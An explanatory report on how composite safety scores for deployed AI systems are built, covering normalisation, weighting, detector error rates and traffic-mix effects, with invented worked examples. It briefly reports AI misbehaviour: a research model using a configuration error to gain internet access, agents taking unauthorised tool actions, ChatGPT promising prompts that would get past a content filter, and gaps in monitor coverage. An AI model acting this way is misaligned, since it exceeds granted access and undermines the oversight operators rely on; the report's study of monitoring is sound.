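# Composite safety scores for deployed AI systems: how scaling, weights and aggregation shape the verdict

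## What a composite safety score is and what it is used to decide

A composite safety score is a single number that summarises several measurements of how safely an AI system behaves while people are using it. The operator of a chatbot may count the replies that an automatic classifier flags as harmful, the complaints from users, the harmless requests that the chatbot refuses, and the actions it takes in other software without permission. Because these counts have different units and normal ranges, a composite puts them on one scale before combining them, usually as a weighted average. A manager, customer or regulator can then read one figure (say, 70 out of 100) instead of several.

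Collecting such counts is part of post-deployment monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as any measurement of an AI system after it is at least partly in operation. The report gives three purposes for monitoring: to check that the system works as expected in real conditions, to track drift and unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using the system in new settings. Tests before release cannot do this alone, because developers mostly run them in controlled environments, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The report sorts monitoring into six categories (functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts) and describes best practices,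 validated methods and common terminology as nascent. Anyone who wants to build a safety score from live traffic therefore has to borrow a method from fields that have combined indicators for longer.

### From raw signals to one number

A *raw signal* is a quantity that an operator records directly from a system in use, such as flags per 10,000 conversations or, on a machine, a temperature reading. A *sub-score* is a raw signal converted to a common scale, which in the examples below runs from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest. The *composite score* is the single number made by combining the sub-scores.

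One simple way to convert a signal needs two limits. The builder chooses a worst value, which earns a sub-score of 0, and a best value, which earns 100, and places everything between them in proportion:

sub-score = 100 × (worst limit − raw signal) / (worst limit − best limit)

The composite is then a weighted sum of the sub-scores s₁ to sₙ, divided by the sum of the weights w₁ to wₙ:

composite score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

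*The need for aggregated indicators in performance asset management* (Galar, Berges and colleagues, 2014) gives the same formula for factory equipment and calls the weighted sum the most popular aggregation method. Dividing by the total weight keeps the composite within the range of its parts. Device scores can therefore be combined into a score for a control loop, loop scores into a score for a unit, and unit scores into a score for a plant.

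### Where the method comes from

The fullest written procedure comes from official statistics. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a joint work with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, deals with indices that rank countries on matters such as competitiveness or sustainable development. More than 160 composite indicators existed by 2006, according to a review that the handbook cites. It lays out ten steps:

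1. Theoretical framework: define what the index should measure, and its parts.
2. Data selection: choose indicators for their soundness and relevance.
3. Imputation of missing data: estimate the gaps, and how reliable the estimates are.
4. Multivariate analysis: study how the indicators vary together.
5. Normalisation: make indicators with different units comparable.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each indicator counts, and whether a good one may offset a bad one.
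7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: find out how far the result depends on the earlier choices.
8. Back to the data: take the composite apart again to see what drives it.
9. Links to other indicators: check it against related measures.
10. Visualisation: present the result clearly and accurately.

Following the ten steps does not make the result objective. According to the handbook, building a composite depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on universally accepted scientific rules, and a composite is justified by its fitness for purpose and its acceptance by peers. The steps are still used as a framework. McDonnell, Dullat and colleagues (2026), in *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, applied them to 325 publications that develop composites for healthcare, and added a review of the measure after it has gone into use.

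The handbook's method works best with data on many countries at one moment, so it is less suited to an operator who has a year of weekly logs from a single chatbot. Its notation labels each value by country and time but then mostly drops the time label, and the handbook lists time series among the subjects for future editions.

Engineers arrived at much the same arithmetic through maintenance. Factories have long tracked key performance indicators, such as yearly maintenance cost divided by the replacement value of the equipment. Galar and colleagues consider these ratios the simplest composites and note that they seldom combine more than two indicators. A health index is a more elaborate composite that engineers compute from sensor readings, tests and inspections to score a machine's condition. CIGRE's *Asset health indices for equipment in existing substations*, a guide from an international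 association of power engineers, describes how to build one for transformers, circuit breakers and similar equipment. The engineer lists the ways the equipment can fail, finds the tests that indicate each failure mode, scores the results and places the equipment in one of, for example, five categories. Most equipment falls in the first two categories and needs no specific action, while the rest gets a plan with a time scale.

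CIGRE sets two conditions for an index, and both apply well beyond substations. Equal scores should mean equal urgency, whatever the type of equipment or failure. A poorer score should always mean a more urgent condition, which rules out any aggregation method that breaks this order.

### Why people want one number, and what they lose

One reason to use a single score is to get attention. The OECD handbook quotes the argument of "aggregators" that a bottom line attracts the media and, through them, policy makers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a similar aim. Twice a year, the institute and an independent panel assess AI companies (nine in the summer 2026 edition) across six domains to make their safety practices visible and comparable and to create reputational pressure. The index covers what companies do rather than how one deployed system behaves. A single number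 also makes it easy to compare this month with last month, and an organisation can tie an action to it, such as requiring somebody to investigate when it falls below a certain value.

A less obvious argument for composites is that a manager who scans a panel of separate indicators still has to form an overall impression, and so combines them by eye. Galar and colleagues report that defenders of composites would rather make that step explicit in a formula. McDonnell and colleagues add research suggesting that people who face too many factors take mental shortcuts that may not be in their interest.

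The "non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators, mainly because they see the weights as arbitrary. They also worry that averaging loses information. A reader who has only the composite cannot tell which component moved, or whether a steady score reflects steady behaviour or a large deterioration offset by a large improvement. The handbook itself lists the danger that a composite disguises serious failings in some dimensions and makes the right remedy harder to identify. In maintenance, the same fault is described as an index not exceeding its critical level although one of its indicators does. The detail usually still exists, but according to a remark that Galar and colleagues quote, decision-makers are too busy to look at it.

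The argument for an open formula is good, but it supports publishing the sub-scores as much as it supports averaging them. Some researchers on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps by calling software tools) decline to average. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how often an agent makes a tool call outside the limits set for it, and treats staying within those limits as a hard constraint that good performance cannot offset. It therefore reports three results separately: the share of runs with a violation, the share of tasks completed, and the success rate among runs without a violation. It includes the last because an agent that fails to act cannot violate its limits, and would look perfectly safe on the violation rate alone.

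### Raising an alarm, tracking a trend, comparing systems

How much the lost detail matters depends on the decision. Hospital regulators faced this problem earlier. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) describe three tasks of the regulator for England's National Health Service: rating every trust (the local organisations that run hospitals and other services) each year, deciding which trusts to inspect, and watching continuously for new problems. They put the data on a common standardised scale where they can, but use different statistical tools for each task. For a deployed AI system, it is useful to distinguish between using a score to raise an alarm, to track a trend and to compare systems.

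An alarm has to go off soon after something goes wrong, and a single dangerous signal has to be enough to trigger it. In formal surveillance, Spiegelhalter and colleagues set the rule for sounding the alarm in advance and follow individual series, in one application more than 200,000 indicators of excess mortality. A composite is awkward to use as an alarm. Rath (2026) proposes one in *Agent Drift* for groups of AI agents whose behaviour may gradually move away from its starting point. The index combines twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the most stable. They fall into four groups: consistency of responses (weight 0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and behavioural boundaries (0.20), which includes how often a human has to step in. The agents count as having drifted when the index, computed over rolling windows of 50 interactions, stays below 0.75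 for three windows in a row.

Requiring three windows gives some protection against a chance dip. But because of the weights, the boundaries group can fall to 0 and the index will still be 0.80, well above the threshold, if the other three groups score 1. Rath worked only with simulations, 847 workflows in all, so the paper shows how a score can be used as a trigger but offers little evidence that the trigger works on live agents.

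There is better evidence for using an alarm only to decide where people should look. To choose trusts for inspection, the English regulator combined many indicators on each care standard and compared the result with the trust's own declaration that it met the standard. It then sent inspectors to the 10% of trusts that looked most doubtful, plus a random sample of the others. In 2006 the inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations in the high-risk group and 13% in the random group. Screening therefore doubled the share of inspected declarations that were rejected, but it would have been a poor basis for a verdict without an inspection, since about three quarters of the declarations in the high-risk group held up.

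To track a trend, the signals, limits and weights have to stay the same from one period to the next. Otherwise the score mixes changes in the system with changes in how it is measured. An index used for comparison often cannot stay the same, because its tests become too easy. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, released the fifth version of its Intelligence Index, which measures capability, not safety. It added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The company also launched a separate Progress Index to follow capability over time on one continuous scale. An operator who replaces the classifier behind a safety score in the middle of the year has the same problem.

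A fair comparison of systems requires that they all face the same conditions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a Safety Index meant to help users choose a model for their purposes. The index combines five evaluations and averages two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. Because the index is based on tests, the company can put the same questions to each model. Live traffic doesn't allow this control, since one company's agent may get simple questions from patient customers while another's deals mostly with people trying to break it.

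Hospital ratings show how much missing measures can distort a ranking. *The problem with composite indicators* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2018) reports that 87% of specialty hospitals in the United States received four or five stars in 2015, against 28% of all hospitals. Specialty hospitals report fewer of the measures, and the ones they do report may not reflect the care they give. Similarly, an AI agent without access to any tools would have no unauthorised actions on its record because it could not take any. Turning scores into grades adds another problem, since a small difference can change the grade. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge dropped from three stars to two because it fell four junior doctors short, out of 417, on an agreement about working hours.

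### An invented example: one agent over two weeks

A hypothetical customer-service agent answers questions and can also act in the company's systems, such as by issuing refunds. All the figures that follow are invented. Each week the agent handles 10,000 conversations and 10,000 agent sessions, which are stretches of work in which it uses tools. Its operator records four raw signals: harmful outputs, unauthorised actions, over-refusals (refusals of harmless requests) and complaints. The best limit is 0 for all four.

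| Raw signal | Worst limit | Week 1 | Sub-score, week 1 | Week 2 | Sub-score, week 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations | 20 | 6 | 70 | 4 | 80 |
| Unauthorised actions per 10,000 sessions | 5 | 1 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Over-refusals per 100 harmless requests | 10 | 4 | 60 | 1 | 90 |
| Complaints per 1,000 conversations | 20 | 8 | 60 | 2 | 90 |
| **Composite score, equal weights** | | | **67.5** | | **70** |

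For example, the six harmful outputs in week 1 give a sub-score of 100 × (20 − 6) / (20 − 0) = 70. With equal weights, a quarter of each sub-score's change is added to the composite. The changes in the sub-scores for harmful outputs, over-refusals and complaints add 2.5, 7.5 and 7.5 points, while the change for unauthorised actions subtracts 15. The composite therefore rises by 2.5 points even though unauthorised actions quadruple that week.

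A manager who follows the trend sees a small improvement. A customer choosing between this agent and a rival with a steady 69 would prefer the rival in week 1 and this agent in week 2. Whoever is responsible for alarms sees in the second row of the table that a signal has risen from one to four, when the operator's own worst limit is five. By CIGRE's condition, the week with the poorer index, week 1, should be the more urgent, but most engineers would surely want to investigate week 2.

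In week 2, the company's customers received fewer harmful replies and fewer pointless refusals than in week 1, and they complained a quarter as often. But the agent took four unauthorised actions, up from one, so it is unclear whether it became safer overall. Different limits, weights or ways of combining the sub-scores could turn the rise in the composite score into a fall, and with counts as low as one and four, the change may be due to chance.

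## Choosing the signals and knowing their errors

In practice, nobody would read all 10,000 of the invented customer-service agent's conversations. The operator would count the ones a program flags and the complaints a few users make, so the table's figure of six harmful outputs in week 1 could be wrong. Before scaling or weighting anything, the builder of a score has to decide which counts to collect and find out how much each one can differ from the true frequency of the behaviour it is meant to measure.

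### What operators can record

The raw signals come in roughly eight kinds:

- Classifier flags. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. Small ones are usually cheap enough to run on every reply.
- Judge-model scores. A judge model is a language model that labels or scores the output of another model. It can follow written criteria and give reasons, but it costs more per conversation.
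- Activation readings. A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply) instead of on the text.
- Refusals. These are easy to count, but somebody still has to decide which of the requests were harmless.
- Complaints and other feedback. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy.
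- Tool-use logs. These show what an agent did, such as which refunds it issued, so they leave less to interpretation. The operator must still define what counts as unauthorised.
- Drift in inputs. Here the operator compares the requests that arrive now with those of an earlier period.
- Incident reports. These cover some of the worst cases, but another workshop participant remarked that incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

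Unlike the other signals, input drift doesn't measure safety, because a change in what people ask is neither safe nor unsafe. It is better to report drift next to the composite score, as a warning that the other signals may no longer be comparable, than to average it in.

Some signals are good for finding problems but poor for scoring them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI had judge models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan stresses that OpenAI does not treat mood as a goal, and one of the examples shows why it shouldn't. A user grew frustrated because ChatGPT had promised that its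 prompts would get past a content filter, and they didn't. If the prompts had worked, the user would presumably have been happier, and a score that rewarded good moods would have gone up.

### What OpenAI says it monitors

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments, and those assessments can continue after deployment. In November 2026 the company published another account of its monitoring, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, employee use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools.

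The headings of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) list several layers in the internal system, including activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The stated purpose is to let responders step in before an incident escalates. This makes the system an alarm in the sense of the previous section, and that purpose doesn't require an accurate estimate of how often models misbehave. EconoTimes reports that monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. That one event would barely have changed a rate of misbehavior per 10,000 sessions.

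SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents receives the full conversation history: messages, chains of thought (the model's written reasoning), tool calls and their outputs. Less than 0.1% of traffic is unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups. That coverage is very good for most purposes, but 0.1% is still 10 sessions in 10,000. If misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 sessions and is more common in unusual setups, much of it could go unmonitored.

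### What an index can leave out

The six monitoring categories in the NIST report make a convenient checklist. The table below lists them alongside the invented agent's four signals and some of the difficulties that Rao and colleagues collected for each category.

| Category and its question | Difficulties in monitoring it | Signals in the invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system still work as intended? | Few reliable labels to check against; no settled baselines; drift is hard to detect | Harmful outputs, over-refusals |
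| Operations: is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines | None |
| Human factors: is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend | Complaints |
| Security: is it safe from attack and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect | Unauthorised actions, in part |
| Compliance: does it follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations | None |
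| Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures; incident logs miss widely spread harm | None |

Three of the six categories have no signal, which isn't always a fault. An operator can reasonably leave server outages out of a safety score if the score's name and description make this clear. Omitting large-scale impacts is more serious. A chatbot might do slight harm to thousands of people without any single conversation looking bad enough to flag, and measuring the other signals more carefully would not add that harm to the score.

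One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes also change if the users are children, doctors or people in elder care. A count per 10,000 conversations gives a harmful reply to a child the same weight as one to a professional tester. Other uses are missing from the operator's logs altogether, for example when employees use AI services on their personal accounts.

Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. I expect a composite to make this worse, because the formula can only include signals that are regularly reported as numbers, and the categories without such numbers are easy to forget afterwards.

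The NIST list records what practitioners and researchers find difficult, based on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It includes no estimate of how common each gap is among operators.

### A quality gate that flagged nothing

A signal can be included in a safety score and collected every day, yet still miss the failures that matter. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent builds a cart over several turns and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The company ran the agent through randomised test conversations, and a judge model scored each one on three points: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. Separately, an automatic gate gave each conversation a pass or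 a fail.

The gate failed none of the conversations in a batch of 100, so a safety score based on it would have been 100. Human reviewers who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge model had flagged much of this. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the confirmation step or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice because its scoring sheet had no better category for them. None of the notes could affect the gate's result, because nobody had connected the gate to the judge's scores. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

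The scoring sheet had no category for half of the 30 recurring problems that the human reviewers found, including those involving allergies. One test, in which a customer mentions a dairy allergy and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway, was also filed under brand voice.

The study covers one company's product, and some of its figures rest on very few cases. In an earlier batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, which is compatible with a true share from 6% to 55%. The wiring fault is much better established, since Zhang and colleagues checked it in the code and it appeared in every batch. An operator can look for the same fault with little effort by planting known violations in test traffic and following them through to the final count.

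### Why a flag rate is not a misbehaviour rate

Suppose now that the wiring works and the detector is a good one. It still makes two kinds of error, missing some true cases and flagging some harmless ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If p is the share of conversations in which the system really misbehaves, then

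flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In 10,000 conversations, the detector raises on average 0.9 true flags from the one bad conversation and about 10 false flags from the other 9,999, so about 92% of the flags are false.

| Per 10,000 conversations | True flags | False flags | All flags |
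|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Misbehaviour doubles | 1.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| False-positive rate rises to 0.12% | 0.9 | 12.0 | 12.9 |

If misbehaviour doubles, the flag rate rises by only 8%. If the system behaves exactly as before but the false-positive rate increases from 0.1% to 0.12%, the flag rate rises by 18%. A new group of users who write about medicine or crime fiction could cause that increase in false positives. Random variation also makes a doubling of misbehaviour hard to detect. To distinguish 11.8 flags per 10,000 conversations from 10.9 with reasonable confidence, the operator would need more than a million conversations in each period.

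Real detectors are often worse than the one in this example. Most produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging. A more cautious threshold catches more true cases but also flags more harmless ones. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set the threshold on labelled examples so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen limit. This worked about as well as more complicated methods and usually raised the alarm earlier. However, the safety classifier Llama Guard never reached a sensitivity of 0.8 on conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. On another dataset, a classifier trained specifically for that dataset reached a sensitivity close to 1. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform.

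In a test on mathematics problems, a separate checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions at a false-alarm rate of around 30%. At the same false-alarm rate, the generating model's own word-by-word confidence, which costs almost nothing to record, caught about half.

That test capped the false-positive rate at values from 5% to 50%, which are sensible when a large share of the outputs is bad. In live traffic where one output in 10,000 is bad, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 500 false flags for each bad output.

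A detector's flags can be correct much more often on a test set than in use, because the share that are correct depends on how common true cases are. Sheahan evaluated the judge models on a set with a higher proportion of problem cases than production traffic, which is the normal way to get enough of them. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of flags are correct if a tenth of the conversations are bad, but 8% are correct if one in 10,000 is.

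### Correcting the flag rate

An operator who knows both error rates can work backwards from the flag rate. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

flag rate = false-positive rate + p × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and became a standard way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models, using specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. With the starting values above, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

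The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of conversations that both people and the detector have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the procedure on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. They estimated how often six models won, using a judge model in place of the voters and calibrating it on a tenth of the human votes. The raw estimates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves considerable uncertainty in the corrected estimates.

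For rare misbehaviour, that cost can be prohibitive. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected estimate. With F for the flag rate, f for the false-positive rate and s for the sensitivity, it reads

variance = [F(1 − F)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of monitored conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful conversations in the calibration set. Monitoring more conversations shrinks only the first term. When p is tiny, the second term dominates, and only more labelled harmless conversations can shrink it.

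In the running example, suppose people have labelled 10,000 harmless conversations. Even with unlimited traffic, the standard error of the corrected rate is then about 3.5 per 10,000, while the rate itself is 1 per 10,000. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 per 10,000 would take about two million labelled conversations. Labelling a random sample of 160,000 conversations from the traffic, without using the detector, would give the same standard error.

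This fits the general finding of Lee and colleagues, who compared spending a fixed labelling budget on plain human labelling with spending it on correcting a judge model. They found that a corrected judge model does best when it is accurate and the true rate is near one half. None of the seven judge models they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat plain human labelling, but one of them was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

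An easier option for most operators is to have people check every flag. Eleven flags per 10,000 conversations is manageable. The rate of confirmed flags is then p × sensitivity, with no false positives, so it doubles when misbehaviour doubles, as long as sensitivity stays the same. The rate is still lower than the true level of misbehaviour because some cases are missed. For rare and serious behaviour, confirmed flags are a much better raw signal than unchecked flags.

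### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. It assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* states explicitly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the difference is small, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error in the numerator.

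The ordering agent's gate is the extreme case. It raised no flags, so there is nothing to scale up, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate. If a gate never responds to bad behaviour, its flag rate will be zero however much bad behaviour occurs.

Outdated error rates are a less obvious problem, and probably a more common one. In the week when the false-positive rate rose to 0.12%, the operator saw 12.9 flags. If the operator still believes the rate is 0.1%, the formula gives 3.2 cases of misbehaviour per 10,000, more than three times the true number. If the rate had instead dropped to 0.08%, the formula would give about −1.2 per 10,000. The operator can see that a negative estimate is wrong, but an estimate three times too high looks normal.

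Published applications mostly have to assume that error rates carry over from one set of data to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often human and AI reviews of scientific papers overlapped. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 (61 of 70) and a specificity of 0.968 (91 of 94), and the correction covered 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls it plausible but untested that the same error rates hold for them. The paper accounts for the small size of the calibration set by redrawing the error rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions. This captures chance variation in the estimated rates, but it can't show whether the judge behaves differently on a new kind of pair.

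The same question comes up whenever an operator replaces the model behind a chatbot. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one calibration can be reused for several models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Those rates may differ, since Pal (2026) found in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* that a judge agreed less with a human checker on models that were easier to attack. A second judge model cannot safely replace the human labels, because the two judges may make the same errors.

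Other estimators need different things to stay constant. One popular alternative, PPI++, starts from the human-labelled rate in the calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rate on new traffic and its flag rate on the calibration set:

estimate = human rate in calibration set + λ × (flag rate in new traffic − flag rate in calibration set)

The analyst chooses the factor λ to minimize the variance, which can give narrower intervals than Rogan-Gladen. But Lee and colleagues show that the basic version of this approach is biased when the share of true cases differs between the calibration set and the traffic. In their simulations, the true rate stayed at 0.5 in the test data and varied from 0.25 to 0.75 in the calibration data. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

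Calibration sets for safety monitoring nearly always contain extra bad cases, which makes Rogan-Gladen the safer choice. The alternatives become attractive if people label a fresh random sample of the traffic each month.

### When the mix of traffic changes

Even with a perfect detector, the overall rate of misbehavior can fall while the rate for each type of use rises. Suppose a company's system misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 chats and 20 of 10,000 agent sessions, and chats make up 90% of its traffic. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 per 10,000. Over the next quarter, both rates rise by half, but the company also launches a free chat app, and the share of agent sessions drops to 3%. The overall rate falls to 0.97 × 1.5 + 0.03 × 30 ≈ 2.4 per 10,000.

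| Misbehaviour per 10,000 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent sessions | 20 | 30 |
| Share of agent sessions in traffic | 10% | 3% |
| Overall rate | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Overall rate at a fixed 90/10 mix | 2.9 | 4.35 |

The system has become 50% worse at every task, yet the overall rate has dropped by almost a fifth. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The sub-score would also improve, from about 86 to 88, with a best limit of 0 and a worst limit of 20 per 10,000.

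The first remedy is to report each kind of traffic (stratum) separately. The second is to keep a single rate but calculate it with a fixed mix, here the original 90% and 10%. This gives 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.35, a 50% rise, and the sub-score falls to about 78.

Reweighting requires choosing a mix of chats and agent sessions, and that choice can decide the verdict. Suppose the rate for chats falls from 1 to 0.5 while the rate for agent sessions rises from 20 to 24. With 90% chats and 10% agent sessions, the overall rate falls from 2.9 to 2.85. With a 50/50 mix, it rises from 10.5 to 12.25. Past traffic is the natural choice for measuring how much harm users encountered, while a mix with more agent sessions suits a company that expects to sell more of them. When the two rates move in opposite directions, though, the honest choice is to report them separately.

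The detector's error rate also depends on the mix of traffic. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% on chats and 0.5% on agent sessions, a mix of 90% chats and 10% agent sessions yields about 14 false flags per 10,000. A 97/3 mix yields about 11, even though neither the system nor the detector has changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction accounts for a change in how often the system misbehaves, but not for a change in the mix, so the operator should estimate the error rates and apply the correction within each stratum before combining the results.

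Splitting the traffic into chats and agent sessions makes the counts for agent sessions small. An operator with 10,000 interactions a week, 3% of them agent sessions, has 300 agent sessions and can expect 0.9 cases a week at a rate of 30 per 10,000. The count will be 0, 1 or 2 in most weeks, which is too few to show whether the rate has changed much. Over a quarter the expected number is about 12, which is enough to notice a large change. The rate for chats can go into a weekly score, but the rate for agent sessions needs a longer window.

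## Putting the signals on one scale

Even with good error rates, the operator of the hypothetical customer-service agent still has four counts in different units. Normalisation, the conversion to a common scale, determines how many complaints count as much as one unauthorised action. In the running example, it can make the improvement look like a deterioration.

### Fixed limits

The example so far has used fixed limits, which the operator sets in advance. With a best limit of 0, the formula for a sub-score simplifies to

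sub-score = 100 − 100 × raw signal / worst limit

The worst limits therefore also determine how many complaints count as much as one unauthorised action. With a limit of 5 unauthorised actions, each one takes off 20 points. With a limit of 20 complaints per 1,000 conversations, it takes 40 extra complaints among the week's 10,000 conversations to take off 20 points. If the weights are equal, one unauthorised action then counts as much as 40 complaints. If the operator raises the limit for unauthorised actions to 10, that number falls to 20, and if the operator lowers the limit to 4, it rises to 50.

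These changes are enough to reverse the verdict. With the limit at 4, the composite falls from 66.25 in week 1 to 65 in week 2, but with the limit at 10, it rises from 70 to 80.

Limits can come from a law, a contract or an external standard. Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, lists an air pollution index with limits at 50% and 500% of the US air quality standards, and notes that choosing such values is always somewhat arbitrary. No comparable standard exists for unauthorised refunds, so an operator can ask the people responsible how many complaints they would accept to prevent one such refund, and derive the limit from their answer. The limit will be rough, but it will be based on a considered judgement.

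### Clipping

A raw signal beyond its worst limit gives a negative sub-score. Builders often replace negative sub-scores with 0, which is called clipping. This prevents one faulty log file from pushing the composite far below zero, but it also gives the same sub-score to every value at or beyond the limit. With a limit of 5 unauthorised actions, the composite for week 2 would be 65 whether the agent took 5 or 500.

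Clipping can make a strict limit lenient. Suppose the operator tolerates at most two unauthorised actions a week. Week 1 then gets a sub-score of 50. Week 2, with four actions, would get −100, but clipping raises it to 0.

| Normalisation | Composite, week 1 | Composite, week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst limit for unauthorised actions 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Worst limit 5 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Worst limit 4 | 66.25 | 65 |
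| Worst limit 2, with clipping | 60 | 65 |
| Worst limit 2, without clipping | 60 | 40 |
| All four limits taken from the two weeks | 25 | 75 |

With clipping, the composite falls only if the limit lies between about 3.3 and 4.3. Below that range, the agent has so few points to lose that the other three signals more than offset the loss.

Some builders clip values at percentiles of past data. According to the OECD handbook, the Environmental Sustainability Index lowers every value above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile and raises every value below the 2.5th percentile to that one. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) rescales some of its anomaly scores to a range of 0 to 1 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training data, or uses an S-shaped curve, which flattens gradually. Trimming extremes is reasonable for country data, where they are often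 errors, but in safety monitoring they may be the events the operator is looking for. A clipped sub-score should therefore always appear with its raw count.

### Limits taken from the data

Min-max normalisation uses the same formula but takes the limits from the observations. For a signal where lower is safer,

sub-score = 100 × (highest observed value − raw signal) / (highest observed value − lowest observed value)

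In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) describe min-max as the most common approach in composite indicators. It is attractive because it needs no judgement about what is acceptable, but that is also its main fault. With only two weeks in the example, every signal scores 0 in one week and 100 in the other, however small the change. Week 1 is better on one signal and week 2 on three, so the composites are 25 and 75.

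A longer record helps, but one extreme week can still distort the scale. If harmful outputs range from 4 to 8 in normal weeks and reach 40 once, a doubling from 4 to 8 lowers the sub-score only from 100 to 89. A new extreme also changes the sub-scores of every earlier week, so the OECD handbook warns that the builder has to recalculate the old composites to keep them comparable.

The jailbreak study by Pal shows what happens when the limits come from a pool of competitors. Pal gave twelve language models 400 plain harmful requests each, then put the same requests inside published jailbreak prompts, which are texts meant to get around a model's refusals. An appendix turns the results into a composite safety score with four sub-scores:

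- the share of the wrapped requests that the model carried out
- the share of incoherent replies, which were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
- the rise in the success rate from plain to wrapped requests, in percentage points
- the difference between the success rates for cybercrime and for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

Pal scaled each of the four signals by min-max over the twelve models, then took the geometric mean of the resulting sub-scores (the fourth root of their product). Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 100, Llama-3.2-1B about 20 and Qwen2.5-0.5B 0.

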